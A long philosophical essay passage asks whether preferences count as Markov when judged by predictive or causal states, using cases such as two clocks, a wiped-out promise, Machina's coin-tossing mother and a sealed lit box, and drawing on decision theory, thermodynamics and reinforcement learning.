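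In their reply, *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014) credit the introduction of causal states with having "solved the subjectivity problem", by which they mean that earlier methods required a modeller to choose a class of models before measuring a system's complexity. Causal states do solve this problem, but somebody must still supply the probabilities and the list of possible readings, and the coin and clock examples show that both can change the answer.

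### Subjective questions with objective answers

Physicists have long faced a similar problem with gases. A *microstate* specifies the position and momentum of every particle, and a *macrostate* groups all the microstates with the same values of a few measured quantities, such as pressure and temperature. It is not obvious whether this grouping is a property of the gas or of whoever is measuring it.

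Shalizi and Moore (2003), in *What Is a Macrostate?*, argue that the subjective and objective views of macrostates are both partly right. If macrostates and their entropy only reflected our ignorance, they write, an ice cube would melt "when I become sufficiently ignorant of it". If macrostates were purely objective, there should be only one correct level of description. But physicists have tested theories that use a fluid's overall temperature and theories that use its local densities, and both work.

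In their procedure, an observer starts with the quantities she can measure, which sort the microstates into groups. If the current measurements don't predict later ones as well as possible, she adds information from earlier measurements. She then merges all histories that give the same predictions, and the merged groups are the causal states. Her choice of measurements is subjective, and the system's dynamics determine everything after that.

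Sometimes the procedure leaves the original measurements as they are, as with the pressure, volume and temperature of an ideal gas near equilibrium. Sometimes it adds distinctions. For example, two magnets with the same present field and magnetisation can respond differently to a change in the field if they were exposed to different fields in the past. The procedure can also remove distinctions. If somebody measures the pressure and internal energy of a litre of gas once a year, the last measurement is useless for predicting the next, so the gas has one causal state.

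Zoe's clock is like the magnet because her current reading doesn't determine the phase, so she also needs her past readings. Shalizi and Moore show that, in principle, a second sensor could always replace the past in such cases. Zoe reads "no" in three phases, so her second sensor would need at least three readings, such as one colour in phases 0 and 1, another in phase 2 and a third in phase 3. Shalizi and Moore warn that the extra sensor may be impractical to build, but the observer can still work out the causal state from her records.

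As with the ideal gas, Petra's current reading is enough to predict all later ones, so the procedure stops immediately with two states. She would never have reason to suspect from her readings that the clock has four phases.

They write that, in general, if a fine measurement already predicts its own future, the causal states of a coarser measurement "cannot be any finer" than the states of the fine one. This is true of the clock, because the phase determines every past reading and so determines Petra's state and Zoe's, but it is false of the switch. A fine measurement could show both the position of the switch and whether the noisy sensor is making a mistake. Its current value is enough to predict its future, and only the position matters for that. The noisy reading is an exact function of the position and the mistake, so it is a coarser measurement, but it has infinitely many causal states.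 After one correct reading of 1 and after three in a row, the fine measurement is in the same state, but the net counts are 1 and 3. The claim fails here because the switch changes at random, so its present position doesn't determine the earlier readings.

Shalizi and Moore summarize their view as "Nature has no preferred questions". Descriptions at different levels coexist because we use them to answer different questions. This is harmless for prediction, since Petra can ask about parity and Zoe about phase 0 without disagreeing. It is a bigger problem when we want to classify preferences, because Petra and Zoe want the same thing and we hoped for one answer to whether they care about the past.

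Two parts of their account create further problems for this use. First, they say observers begin with variables they can measure *and* that interest them. If Petra chose her sensor to suit her wish, she would choose Zoe's, and her preference would be Markov because of what she wants. But the state must not depend on the preference we are judging. Second, they acknowledge that they don't explain why it is legitimate to use probabilities for a large mechanical system. They suspect the answer lies in how quickly such systems mix, together with an assumption that the world's initial conditions are "generic". So we can't tell from their division into subjective measurements and objective dynamics which probabilities to use for the coin.

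### Is a relative state a subjective one?

Philosophers of physics still debate how far thermodynamics depends on us. Robertson and Prunkl (2023), in *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, defend its objectivity with an example of two gases separated by a partition in a container. Alice has equipment that can tell the gases apart, and Bob doesn't. When the gases mix, the entropy rises for Alice because she has lost a chance to extract work from them. It stays the same for Bob, who never had that chance. The entropy therefore depends on what each of them can do, not on their opinions.

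Robertson and Prunkl compare this to special relativity, where the time between two events depends on the reference frame but everyone agrees what it is in a given frame. They conclude that a relative quantity is less fundamental than an absolute one but no less objective. The clock fits this well, since Zoe and Petra can agree that it has two states for Petra's parity sensor and four for Zoe's sensor.

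The comparison with reference frames is only partial, though, because in relativity an observer can convert her measurements of when and where an event happened into those of any other frame. Zoe can work out Petra's state from her own, but Petra can't work out Zoe's without adding her own count of the ticks. For the two sensors on the switch, neither state determines the other, since the net count may be −2 while the switch is at 1.

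Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, argue that the choice between objective and subjective is too coarse. They distinguish concepts that are epistemic (to do with what someone knows) from those that are relational or relative to someone's means. Petra and Zoe know the same things but have different equipment, so the difference between their states is relative to their means. The difference between the coin's two observers is epistemic, because they have the same equipment but different knowledge. An interface can record equipment but doesn't include a prior, so two observers with the same interface can still disagree about how many states the coin has.

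### Which interface to use

The most modest reply to these cases is to call a preference Markov only relative to a stated environment and interface, and also relative to a prior if credences are involved. Each label would then be true or false regardless of anyone's opinion, and it would still be useful. For example, an agent that remembers only its predictive state can always tell when to stop Zoe's clock, but with Petra's sensor it can't tell two ticks from four. A designer who wanted to reward the agent based on its current state and action would face the same limit.

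Rosas and colleagues consider how to simulate the surroundings of a simple robot. The simulation could leave out regions of the planet that the robot can't reach and quantum effects too small to matter. The interface that remains depends only on the possible actions, the possible outcomes and the statistical relation between them, so it would be the same for any controller in that robot, however intelligent.

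But if we accept this reply, we can't hope to learn something about a preference without choosing a point of view, because nothing in the theory determines which interface to use. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) study systems that a scientist has divided into two interacting parts. They prove that, for any such division, each part's past has a unique minimal summary that is sufficient for predicting the other part's next step. They also offer a way to rate divisions, by measuring how much the two parts' next steps depend on each other once we know the past. While a clock is running, its past makes its next reading certain, so this measure can't favour Zoe's sensor over Petra's.

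The boundaries of an interface can also be vague. If Petra's actions include walking across the room to look at a sensor like Zoe's on her own clock, her clock has four states. If she would have to buy the sensor first, or wait ten years for someone to invent it, the answer is less clear. Robertson and Prunkl discuss a similar worry about the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who thought that only our present inability to handle single molecules stops us from getting round the second law of thermodynamics. They reject his view partly because people can now handle single molecules and still can't build more efficient engines. That reply doesn't carry over to the predictive state, because a new sensor can change the number of states.

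Another reply is to use the sensors of a whole class of agents, such as human beings. *How macrostates come about?*, by Gömöri, Gyenis and Hofer-Szabó, discusses a related idea from the philosophers Meir Hemmo and Orly Shenker. For Hemmo and Shenker, a macrostate is a set of microstates that an observer can tell apart from other sets because the observer's physical condition becomes correlated with it. A thermometer and a pressure gauge therefore group the microstates of the same gas differently. They add that the sets people can distinguish overlap usefully with those that obey simple laws, but they regard this as a contingent fact about how humans are built. This overlap may explain why human senses are a convenient standard, but it doesn't make them the right one for other agents.

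A class of agents would also need a rule for combining its members' states. We could keep only the distinctions that every member's state makes, or we could give everybody all the sensors. These rules disagree even for small classes:

| Class of agents | Only shared distinctions | All sensors together |
|---|---|---|
| Petra and Zoe, watching the same clock | 2 states | 4 states |
| owners of the error-free and the noisy sensor, on the same switch | 1 state | 2 states |

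Under the first rule, wanting to stop after a multiple of four ticks is history-dependent for both women, and under the second it is Markov for both. In the second row, an agent with both sensors on the switch has only two states, because the error-free reading makes the noisy ones useless for prediction. Wanting to stop when the noisy 1s lead by three is therefore history-dependent for this agent, although it is Markov for an agent with only the noisy sensor. Pooling sensors can thus remove a fact from the state as well as add one.

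The last reply is to imagine sensors that register every physical detail. This leads to the complete physical state, since a microstate that evolves by itself is its own causal state, as Shalizi and Moore note. They estimate that it takes 33.3 bits to specify the internal energy of a cubic centimetre of argon, and about $6.6 \times 10^{20}$ bits to specify its microstate.

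## A promise that leaves no trace

An agent can also care about a past event that its sensors will never register again. Suppose Eva tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she promises a stranger that she will leave the building by the left door, and if it lands tails, by the right door. The stranger writes her promise on a whiteboard and leaves for good. A cleaner then wipes the board, and Eva leaves by one of the two doors, which both open onto the same street.

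While the writing is still there, the test "look at the board and read 'left'" has probability 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so the two histories lead to different states. Once the cleaner has wiped the board, Eva would find it blank and would find the same street behind either door, whichever promise she had made. Every test now has the same probability after either history, so both histories lead to the same predictive state. An event is *predictively inert* if it doesn't change the probability of any test, so Eva's promise is now predictively inert.

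Keeping the promise is worth 1 to Eva and breaking it is worth 0. If she promised left, she prefers the left door, and if she promised right, she prefers the right one. Her ranking reverses within a single state, so her preference is history-dependent. Now suppose she follows a rule that looks only at the state and opens the left door with probability $q$. The chance that she keeps her promise is

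$$\tfrac12 q + \tfrac12(1-q) = \tfrac12,$$

so no such rule does better than tossing another coin at the door. A rule based on her history can keep the promise every time, and it needs only one bit of preference memory, as Mina did for her last task.

Suppose that the stranger has left a machine in the street that pays Eva 5 dollars if she comes out by the promised door. The test "open the left door and get paid" now has probability 1 after heads and 0 after tails, so there are two states again, and Eva's preference is Markov even if she doesn't want the money. Somebody who wants only the 5 dollars opens the same door and also has a Markov preference, so we can't tell from the Markov property which of them cares about the promise. Eva's preference would be Markov even if the machine paid her for breaking her promise, because it only matters that the promise affects what she may observe.

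### Three ways a past event can matter

Eva's promise changes which door is best, but past events can matter to people without changing any later choice. Let $h$ be the history so far and $f$ a possible future.

Sometimes the value of a past event is already counted. A person who had a happy holiday last summer may think her life has gone better for it, but this has no bearing on whether to have soup or salad tonight. Her utility has the form

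$$U(hf) = G(h) + V(f),$$

where $G(h)$ is the value of what has happened and $V(f)$ the value of what is to come. The holiday adds the same amount to every plan, so it never affects how she ranks them.

Sometimes the value attaches to a single action and the observation that follows it. A grocer who hates lying feels bad whenever he tells a customer that sour milk is fresh. Whether the milk is sour is part of the state, so a Markov reward can include a penalty for the lie:

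$$U = \sum_t \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

He can therefore care about his actions as well as their results. The penalty affects his choice when he is about to lie, and afterwards it is part of $G(h)$, like the holiday.

Finally, a past event can change which later choice is best. A father baths his baby twins one after the other every evening, and he wants to start with whichever went second the night before. The babies neither mind nor remember. For two predictively equivalent histories $h$ and $h'$, there are two plans $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

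$$V_h(\pi) > V_h(\pi') \quad \text{but} \quad V_{h'}(\pi) < V_{h'}(\pi').$$

His preference therefore depends on history. A reward based only on the current state and action cannot represent it, because bathing the same baby first is fair after one history and favouritism after the other.

A promise can also matter too little to change the choice. Suppose Eva prefers the left door by $v$ because of its view, and keeping a promise is worth $k$ to her. Left then beats right by $v + k$ if she promised left and by $v - k$ if she promised right. With $v = 3$ and $k = 1$, the margins are 4 and 2, so she goes left either way and her preference is Markov. If the building charges her a toll of 3 to use the left door, the margins become 1 and −1, and her preference is history-dependent. She cares about promises as much as before, but the toll cancels the view's advantage, so the promise now decides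 which door she takes.

### A mother who tosses a coin

The best-known case of this kind in decision theory comes from the economist Mark Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). A mother has one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. The coin favours her daughter. Before the toss, tossing was better than giving her daughter the treat. It seems that it should still be better now, so she should toss again. The same reasoning would apply after every toss, and neither child would ever get the treat. But the mother actually wants to honour the result.

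In *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, Bradley and Stefánsson explain such preferences by suggesting that chances are valuable in themselves, and that a half chance of a good is often worth more than half as much as the good itself. Suppose a chance $p$ of the treat is worth $\sqrt p$ to a child. Then giving the treat to either child outright is worth $1 + 0 = 1$ in total, and a fair toss is worth $2\sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.41$.

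They reply that tossing again would be unfair. If the mother honours tails but tosses again after heads, her daughter's overall chance is ¼ and her son's is ¾. That is worth $\sqrt{1/4} + \sqrt{3/4} \approx 1.37$, which is less than 1.41. They also mention another explanation, which they think is compatible with theirs, that the treat is the daughter's by right once she has won the toss.

The two explanations disagree about whether it matters if the mother forgets how the coin landed. If she then picks a child at random, each child still has an overall chance of ½, so forgetting makes no difference if she wanted only to give her children equal chances. But if the winner has a right to the treat, a random pick violates that right half the time, so she has to remember the toss to respect it.

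Suppose the mother wants to respect that right and tosses the coin alone in the kitchen. Neither child knows about the toss, so whatever she does next will have the same effects after heads as after tails. Her preference is history-dependent, like Eva's. But if the children are watching, the test "give the treat to the son and hear the daughter protest" has a different probability after heads than after tails. The result is then part of the state, and the mother's preference is Markov.

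### Branches not taken

The argument for tossing again treats everything that can no longer happen as irrelevant. Peter Hammond, an economist, made this idea precise using *decision trees*, which are branching diagrams with points where the agent chooses, points where chance decides, and a consequence at the end of each branch. A *norm* names the acceptable options at every point of choice. Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, sets three requirements for a norm:

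1. It covers every possible finite tree.
2. At any point in a tree, it recommends what it would recommend if the tree began there.
3. It is *consequentialist*, meaning that if two trees make the same consequences available with the same probabilities, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both.

If $F(T)$ is the set of probability distributions over consequences that an agent can bring about in tree $T$, and $\Phi(T)$ is the set that acceptable behaviour can bring about, the third requirement is

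$$F(T) = F(T') \;\Rightarrow\; \Phi(T) = \Phi(T').$$

Suppose the only consequences for the mother are "daughter gets the treat" and "son gets the treat", and she faces a tree that begins with a toss. After tails, the son gets the treat. After heads, she chooses between the children. By the second requirement, she may choose either child at that point, because she would be indifferent if the tree began there. So in the tree as a whole, she may either give each child a chance of ½ or make sure that her son gets the treat. By the third requirement, both must be acceptable when she faces a single choice between tossing and giving the treat to her son. But she strictly prefers to toss, so her behaviour breaks at least one of the requirements.

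Hammond proves in general that a norm meeting all three must rank gambles consistently and satisfy the independence axiom, the rule that mixing each of two gambles with the same third one does not change their order. If acceptable choices also vary continuously with the probabilities, the agent maximises expected utility.

The second requirement has much the same effect as the predictive state. If the consequences are things the agent will observe, the agent faces the same decision tree after two predictively equivalent histories. An agent that meets Hammond's requirements must then make the same choices after both, so its preference is Markov.

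But Hammond allows consequences to include things the agent will never observe. He says that if someone remembers a resolution and it matters ethically, the consequences should include the resolution and whether she honoured it. "Left door, promise kept" and "left door, promise broken" are then different consequences, and Eva meets all three requirements. Similarly, "daughter gets the treat she won" differs from "daughter gets the treat her brother won", so the mother can honour the toss. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted an AI-written summary of Hammond's original theorems, and Hammond praised the summary. According to it, anything that ought to affect the decision, including regret and sunk costs, has to be among the consequences.

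Critics have argued that this makes the theory empty. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out that consequentialism becomes a tautology if consequences can include everything relevant to an act. The economist Amartya Sen favoured a broad notion of consequence but thought some moral assessments would still not fit it. Hammond replied that one could always broaden the notion further. He accepted that consequentialism has no content until somebody specifies what counts as a consequence, and preferred to argue about what should count.

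As with state augmentation, any preference fits Hammond's requirements if the modeler can put enough of the past into the consequences. The predictive definition removes this freedom, but then the preferences of Eva and the mother in the kitchen no longer fit.

### Two ways to resist

Machina objects to cutting off the branches that did not happen. He argues that for someone like the mother, a risk she has already borne is gone because she has "consumed" it, which doesn't make it irrelevant. After heads she should therefore keep the tails branch, in which her son would have got the treat, in her calculation. This is how her options compare after heads, using the square-root values:

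| Option after heads | Value if she ignores the tails branch | Value if she keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| give the treat to her daughter | 1 | 1.41 |
| give the treat to her son | 1 | 1 |
| toss again and honour the result | 1.41 | 1.37 |

If she keeps the tails branch, her best option is to do what she planned, but she then has to remember what could have happened as well as what did.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defends *resolute choice*, in which an agent adopts a plan and later carries it out because it is the plan. In *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, McClennen (1990) argues that Hammond's principle is closely related to four conditions of his own. One of them, *separability*, requires an agent to choose at each point as if the problem began there, and a resolute agent rejects it. Machina's mother gives the treat to her daughter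 because that is what she prefers after the toss, all things considered. A resolute mother might feel drawn to toss again and still refuse, because she had settled on a plan. Gustafsson (2022) devotes a chapter of *Money-Pump Arguments* to the case against resolute choice.

With either reply, what the mother does after the toss depends on something other than the state of the kitchen. But Bradley and Stefánsson show that people can depart from expected utility without caring about the past. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, a person holds one of 100 lottery tickets. If her ticket is numbered 1 to 11, she can choose between a guaranteed million dollars and a gamble that pays five million on tickets 2 to 11 and nothing on ticket 1. Tickets 12 to 100 pay a million in one version of the lottery and nothing in the other. Many people who have to choose before the draw take the guaranteed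 million in the first version and the gamble in the second.

Suppose she chooses only after learning that her ticket is one of the first eleven. What the other tickets would have paid no longer affects anything she may observe, so the two versions lead to the same state. If she still chose differently between them, her preference would be history-dependent. Bradley and Stefánsson think that if she wants to avoid risk or regret, she should take the certain million in both versions, since either way she can now avoid all risk, so her ranking is the same after both histories. They think fairness gives people a reason to let what could have happened affect their preferences, but aversion to risk or regret does not.

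### Rings, sailors and winnings at cards

Many ordinary concerns, such as the concern for authenticity, have the same structure as Eva's promise. Suppose a widow owns her wedding ring and a perfect copy, and she remembers which box each is in. She wants to wear the original. If no test can tell the rings apart, the histories "original in the left box" and "original in the right box" lead to the same state, so her preference between the boxes is history-dependent.

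Another is *desert*, or giving people what they have earned. Two sailors died in a storm, and only the harbour master saw which of them launched the lifeboat. He wants to put one of their names on a plaque. Neither man left any family, nobody else knows who launched the lifeboat, and visitors would react the same way to either name, so the deed is not part of the state. It would have been if the sailors had survived, because the one he passed over might have complained.

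People also care whether they got something honestly. Suppose a man has won 50 dollars at cards from strangers he will never meet again. He wants to keep the money if he won fairly and give it away if he cheated, even though it would buy the same things either way.

In each case, an institution could keep a record that affects what the agent may observe:

| Concern | Without a record | With a record | A test that the record affects |
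|---|---|---|---|
| wearing the original ring | history-dependent | Markov | take the left-hand ring to the jeweller and find its number in his register |
| honouring the right sailor | history-dependent | Markov | put up the first name and hear that it contradicts the ship's log |
| keeping only fair winnings | history-dependent | Markov | keep the money and get a call from the casino about its camera footage |

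A record does this only if it is accurate after every history that could occur. Suppose the jeweller sometimes enters the wrong number, and the widow once noticed him do so. The register may then point to the left box when the original is there, but also when the original is in the right box and he made a mistake. These two histories can lead to the same state, but she wants a different box in each, so her preference again depends on the history.

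Institutions such as registers, courts and contracts exist partly to give past actions future effects. Someone who signs a contract may take her commitment as seriously as someone who makes a private promise, but only the signer can expect a court to enforce her commitment. Under the predictive definition, the signer's preference for keeping her word can therefore be Markov while the promiser's is history-dependent.

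### A description or a criticism

On one reading, the proposal gets these cases right. Eva has no reason to expect a different future after one promise than after the other, so her choice of door must depend on something other than her prospects. The same is true of the widow, the harbour master and the card player. If we want to know whether someone cares about more than the future, we should want a definition that picks these people out.

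On another reading, the proposal treats ordinary moral concerns as a defect. The state is supposed to describe how things are, so leaving the promise out may suggest that it no longer counts. The omission can have practical effects. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume a Markov reward, and an agent built around the predictive state would keep its promises half the time. Someone who thinks a promise creates an obligation that exists *now* could also say that Eva's preference concerns the present, and that the predictive state omits a present fact because that fact has no effects.

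I think the label is fair to Eva as a description, because it doesn't sort preferences by how reasonable or moral they are. Tom's fondness for betting after tails and the father's wish to treat his twins equally are both history-dependent. Vera's preference for resetting the switch at her lucky number is Markov, as is the greed of somebody who keeps a promise only for the 5 dollars.

A Markov preference can still be about the past, so the first reading goes too far if we take "Markov" to rule this out. Even when the jeweller keeps an accurate register, the widow wants the ring from her wedding, and the register at most helps her find it. If a preference is history-dependent, the agent cares about something beyond its prospects, but an agent with a Markov preference may care about the past just as much, in an environment where the past happens to affect what comes next.

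### What would make it irrational

Calling a preference irrational is a further step. One common test of rationality is whether an agent makes plans that it will later want to abandon. Eva passes this test, as does anyone who maximises the expected value of a utility on complete histories. If $a$ is the first action of plan $\pi$, then

$$V_h(\pi) = \sum_o e(o \mid h, a)\, V_{hao}(\pi),$$

so the value of a plan now is the average of its values after each possible next observation. If some other way of continuing would be better after one of those observations, then a plan that switched to it would have been better from the start. The best plan therefore remains best as the agent carries it out, whether or not its preference is Markov.

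Another test is whether somebody can exploit the agent. If Eva has promised to take the left door and it costs 10 cents, she may pay even though the right door is free and leads to the same street. Like the traveller who went round in a circle, she has wasted her money only if she sees the doors purely as a way to get somewhere.

Honouring the past can also leave other people worse off. In a case from Bradley and Stefánsson, a decision maker can give a good to Robbie outright or toss a coin between two other people, in which case the winner receives slightly less, say 0.9 of the good. With the square-root values, the toss is worth $0.9 \cdot 1.41 \approx 1.27$, and giving the good to Robbie is worth 1. But once the coin has landed, she can still give Robbie all of the good instead of giving the winner 0.9 of it, and if she considers only what lies ahead, she should. Bradley and Stefánsson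 reply that taking the good from the winner would destroy the benefit of the fair chances she had already conferred. She could foresee this before the toss, so she is not inconsistent if she tosses the coin and honours the result.

Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, bases rationality on avoiding consequences that the agent could have predicted it would regret. He concludes that preferences are irrational if they violate the independence axiom. But this counts against Eva only if we also assume that consequences include only what the agent may still observe. If they include whether she kept her promise, she would regret opening the other door.

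To conclude that history-dependent choices are irrational, we therefore need a premise such as "a rational agent's choices may depend only on what it can still expect to observe." This is a claim about what is worth caring about, and consistency alone does not support it. It would need a separate argument that applies to promises and fair turns as well as to superstitions about coins.

The usual argument against violating separability is that agents who do so end up worse off by their own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that this objection fails if an agent's attitudes to uncertain prospects help to define its ends, because then we can't show that its later choices are irrational. The same reasoning applies to Eva if keeping her word is one of her ends.

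Hammond also quotes a different definition, from the economist Itzhak Gilboa, under which a person's behaviour is irrational if she would want to change it once somebody had explained it to her. The statistician Leonard Savage gave an example of such behaviour. A man buying a car for \$2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio that brings the price to \$2,228.41, because the difference seems small. Then he realises that if he already owned the car, he would never pay \$93.85 for a radio, and concludes that he was making a mistake. Under Gilboa's definition, each history-dependent preference has to be judged separately. Tom might be embarrassed to learn that his bets depend on a toss that makes no difference to the next one, or he might say that he enjoys betting after tails. Eva already knows that her choice of door will have no consequences, so explaining this to her would give her no new reason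 to break her promise.

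## A light in a sealed box that no signal leaves

The predictive state can also leave out something that is happening now. Marta has a sealed box with a light inside and a button on the outside that toggles the light. No light, heat or sound gets out, and she can't open the box. At each step she presses the button or waits, and either way she observes nothing. The light starts off, so it is on after an odd number of presses.

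After every history, a test has probability 1 if all its observations are "nothing", and 0 otherwise. The box therefore has one predictive state, however often she has pressed. Suppose Marta wants the light to be on after her next action:

| Presses so far | The light now | Press | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | off | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | on | 0 | 1 |

There is only one predictive state, and her ranking reverses within it, so her preference is history-dependent. Her preference memory is one bit, the parity of her presses. Using only the predictive state, she would have to press with the same probability at every step, and if that probability were above zero, the light would be on half the time in the long run. If she remembers the parity, she can press once and then leave the button alone.

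### A wish about the present

Marta's light is on or off right now, because a bulb is burning in the box after three presses and not after two. Nobody can say that it is over and no longer matters, as someone could say of Eva's promise. Petra's clock had a similar problem, since its phase was a present fact that she couldn't see, but she could have used Zoe's sensor.

The label also fits Marta less well than it fits Eva. Eva cares which promise she made, but Marta cares about the number of presses only as evidence about the light. Karl doesn't care about the light but likes the number of presses to be odd. If the light had been on at the start, Marta would want an even number and Karl would still want an odd one. But when the light is off at the start, they rank every plan the same way after every history. The check for Markov preferences uses only these rankings, so it can't distinguish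 a wish about the present from a wish about the past. It is still right about the memory, because both of them need to remember the same bit.

### Different boxes that look the same

Singh and colleagues treat the table of histories and tests as the system itself, so a sealed box with a light and a sealed empty box count as the same system. Many other boxes have this table too:

| Contents of the box | Presses needed to get a light on |
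|---|---|
| a light that starts off and changes at every press | 1 |
| a light that starts on and changes at every press | 0 |
| a light that starts off and changes at every third press | 3 |
| nothing | impossible |

We can't learn from the interface which of these lights, if any, a preference could be about. In *AI in a vat*, Rosas and colleagues suggest that a designer should consider all the world models that an agent could not tell apart, then choose one based on their own priorities. A designer who wants the simulation that takes the least computation would choose the empty box. This is sensible for simulations, but the predictive definition was supposed to make such choices unnecessary.

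*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two hypotheses about an agent's hidden reward. The agent should always take the first action under one hypothesis and the second action under the other. Its observations carry no information, so no experiment can show which hypothesis is right.

An agent in this position can replace the hidden reward with its expected value. If Marta thinks the light started on with probability $p$, her expected reward after history $h$ is

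$$\hat r(h) = \begin{cases} p & \text{after an even number of presses,}\\ 1-p & \text{after an odd number.}\end{cases}$$

So far $p$ has been 0. If $p = \tfrac12$, every plan has the same value after every history, so her preference is Markov only because she has no ranking to reverse. If $p = 0.49$, her preference is history-dependent again. Whether her preference counts as Markov can therefore depend on a tiny difference in her opinion about the starting position, and no observation could correct that opinion.

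Kosoy points out that the replacement preserves expected utility but not *regret*, which is how far an agent falls short of one that knew the true environment from the start. If $p = \tfrac12$, Marta expects the light to be on half the time whatever she does, while an agent that knew the starting position could keep it on. Her regret should therefore be ½ per step. But if we judge the informed agent by the expected reward, it also gets only ½ per step, and her regret is zero.

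### Adding a window

One reply is to expand the interface so that someone could see the light. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers on the outside. The box has a shuttered window. If the agent opens the shutter, it sees the metal inside, but the machinery then moves chaotically and ruins the metal's shape. The agent can look occasionally to learn what its levers do, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to make any paperclips.

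Suppose Marta's box also had a shutter, and opening it showed the light briefly and then broke the bulb. Her preference would then be Markov even if she never opened the shutter, just as Petra's would be if her clock had a chime button she never pressed.

This answer is right for a box with a shutter, but Marta's box doesn't have one. If we imagine a shutter because we think her wish should count as a wish about the present, the state depends on the preference we are judging, which breaks the second requirement. If we choose the window for some other reason, the definition still fails the third requirement, because the state depends on which sensors we imagine. For example, a window that showed only the wiring would leave her preference history-dependent.

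If we instead pooled everyone's sensors, as with Petra and Zoe, the state would include the light only while someone in the box, such as an electrician locked in with it, could sense it. If the electrician fell permanently asleep, the state would no longer include the light, even though the light was still on.

### Adding the light to the model

We could also put the light into the state directly by using a *causal model*, which specifies a system's variables and which of them affect which others. Marta's presses affect the light, but the light affects nothing she observes. If the state includes the light, her preference is Markov.

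This reply needs a rule for which hidden variables to admit. In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky suggests that a statement can be true or false of our universe if it concerns things we can reach by following causal links from ourselves, forwards or backwards. If Marta watched an electrician install the bulb and seal the box, she can refer to the light as the one the electrician installed. By this standard, the claim that a chocolate cake briefly formed in the centre of the Sun one day in 2003 is meaningful but false, although nobody could ever test it.

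We can't use the rule to decide which causal model to believe. A commenter on the essay notes that we can explain any set of observations by linking them all to one cause, such as God's will, so we also need a reason to prefer simpler models. Without one, we could suppose that the gambler's coin is connected to a hidden lamp that lights up after tails. The lamp wouldn't change the result of any test, but it would make Tom's fondness for betting after tails a Markov preference. Despite their name, causal states don't solve this problem either. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas and colleagues warn that unless we observe the whole system, these states may not show what would happen under different conditions.

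Yudkowsky defends a preference for simplicity in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. He imagines sending a photon towards empty space. Because the expansion of the universe is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect us, even in principle. He argues that we should still believe it exists, because its existence follows from laws that we have tested in other ways, and supposing that it vanishes would add a law. On his account, a theory's complexity depends on the length of its laws, not on the number of things that obey them. There are about $2^{100}$ theories that take 100 bits to write down, so we need roughly 100 bits of evidence to single one out.

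He calls the photon an *implied* invisible and contrasts it with an *additional* one, which we would have to believe in separately. If Marta saw the electrician at work, what she knows about bulbs and wiring implies the light. The lamp attached to Tom's coin is additional. This distinction is an advantage of the reply, but it depends on evidence from outside the box. Given only the presses and the blank observations, the simplest model always returns "nothing" and has no light in it.

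People also disagree about how to measure simplicity. One commenter on the essay doubts that the measure should ignore the memory a model uses. If it included memory, that would count against keeping track of a light that affects no observation. *This Territory Does Not Exist*, a 2020 essay, objects that Solomonoff induction, the formal method Yudkowsky cites, predicts by averaging over many programs that contain different hidden things. It therefore doesn't select one list of hidden variables. Unless we can justify a single choice, this reply fails the requirement of uniqueness.

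The other difficulty is that the laws of physics imply too much for our purpose. They imply that Marta's light is on, but also that the ink from Eva's promise is still somewhere on the cleaner's cloth. If the state includes every such trace, Eva's preference is Markov, and so is almost everybody else's.

### Only observable differences count

The last reply is to keep the definition and deny that it leaves anything out. *Verificationists* hold that a claim has meaning only if it makes a difference to what someone could observe. *This Territory Does Not Exist* defends a strong version of this view for claims about what "really exists". On the essay's view, we shouldn't say that the distant photon disappears, because asking whether it exists is meaningless. Our theory includes a photon, but we use the theory only to make predictions.

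The discussion under *This Territory Does Not Exist* includes a test that counts a claim as meaningless if we can replace it with any alternative without changing what we expect to experience. "The light is on" is meaningless by this test after three presses, since Marta would expect the same observations if the light were off. A verificationist could therefore say that her preference, like Karl's, concerns only the number of presses, and that "history-dependent" is the correct label for both.

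Kosoy formalizes a similar idea, but only for rewards. Her *instrumental states* are defined by what the agent could observe under any course of action, and are the same as the predictive states. An *instrumental reward* is a continuous function of these states, and its value for a mixture of states is the weighted average of its values for each. She proves that these are exactly the rewards that some experiment can estimate without bias. The sealed box has one instrumental state, so every instrumental reward is constant there and none can represent Marta's wish.

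The averaging condition makes this stricter than requiring a Markov reward. Vera wanted to reset the noisy switch when its net count was six. Every count gives each test the same probability as some lottery over the switch's two positions, so an instrumental reward for a count must be a weighted average of the rewards for those positions. A reward that is zero at two other counts must therefore be zero for both positions, and so also at six.

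Kosoy also considers rewards that depend on the history as well as the instrumental state. Marta's reward is of this kind. But such rewards can make any policy optimal, as Shah's construction did, so without further restrictions we can't use them to distinguish intelligent behaviour from twitching. This is a good reason to study the narrower class, but it doesn't show that wishes outside that class are meaningless, and Kosoy doesn't claim it does.

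Verificationists leave the predictive state unchanged, so it still meets the first two requirements. It fails the third because what counts as a fact depends on the observer. "The light is on" is meaningful to the electrician in the box but meaningless to Marta. What counts as a fact may also change over time. A commenter on the 2020 essay imagines seeing a die land on six and then erasing the memory, and asks whether the claim that it landed on six then becomes meaningless. Similarly, if Marta could see the light until someone covered the window, "the light is on" would then become meaningless to her, although nothing in the box had changed.

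*The Short Case for Verificationism* (2020) offers an argument that might avoid this dependence on the observer. It supposes that we might live in a multiverse that contains every mathematically possible world. We would then exist in many worlds at once, and claims about what exists would be meaningless because they would be true in some of those worlds and false in others. In such a multiverse, Marta might stand outside lit boxes, dark boxes and empty ones. But her wish would still make sense, because she could want more of the boxes to be lit, and if most of the lights were off to begin with, pressing once would be better than not pressing.

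### People beyond any possible contact

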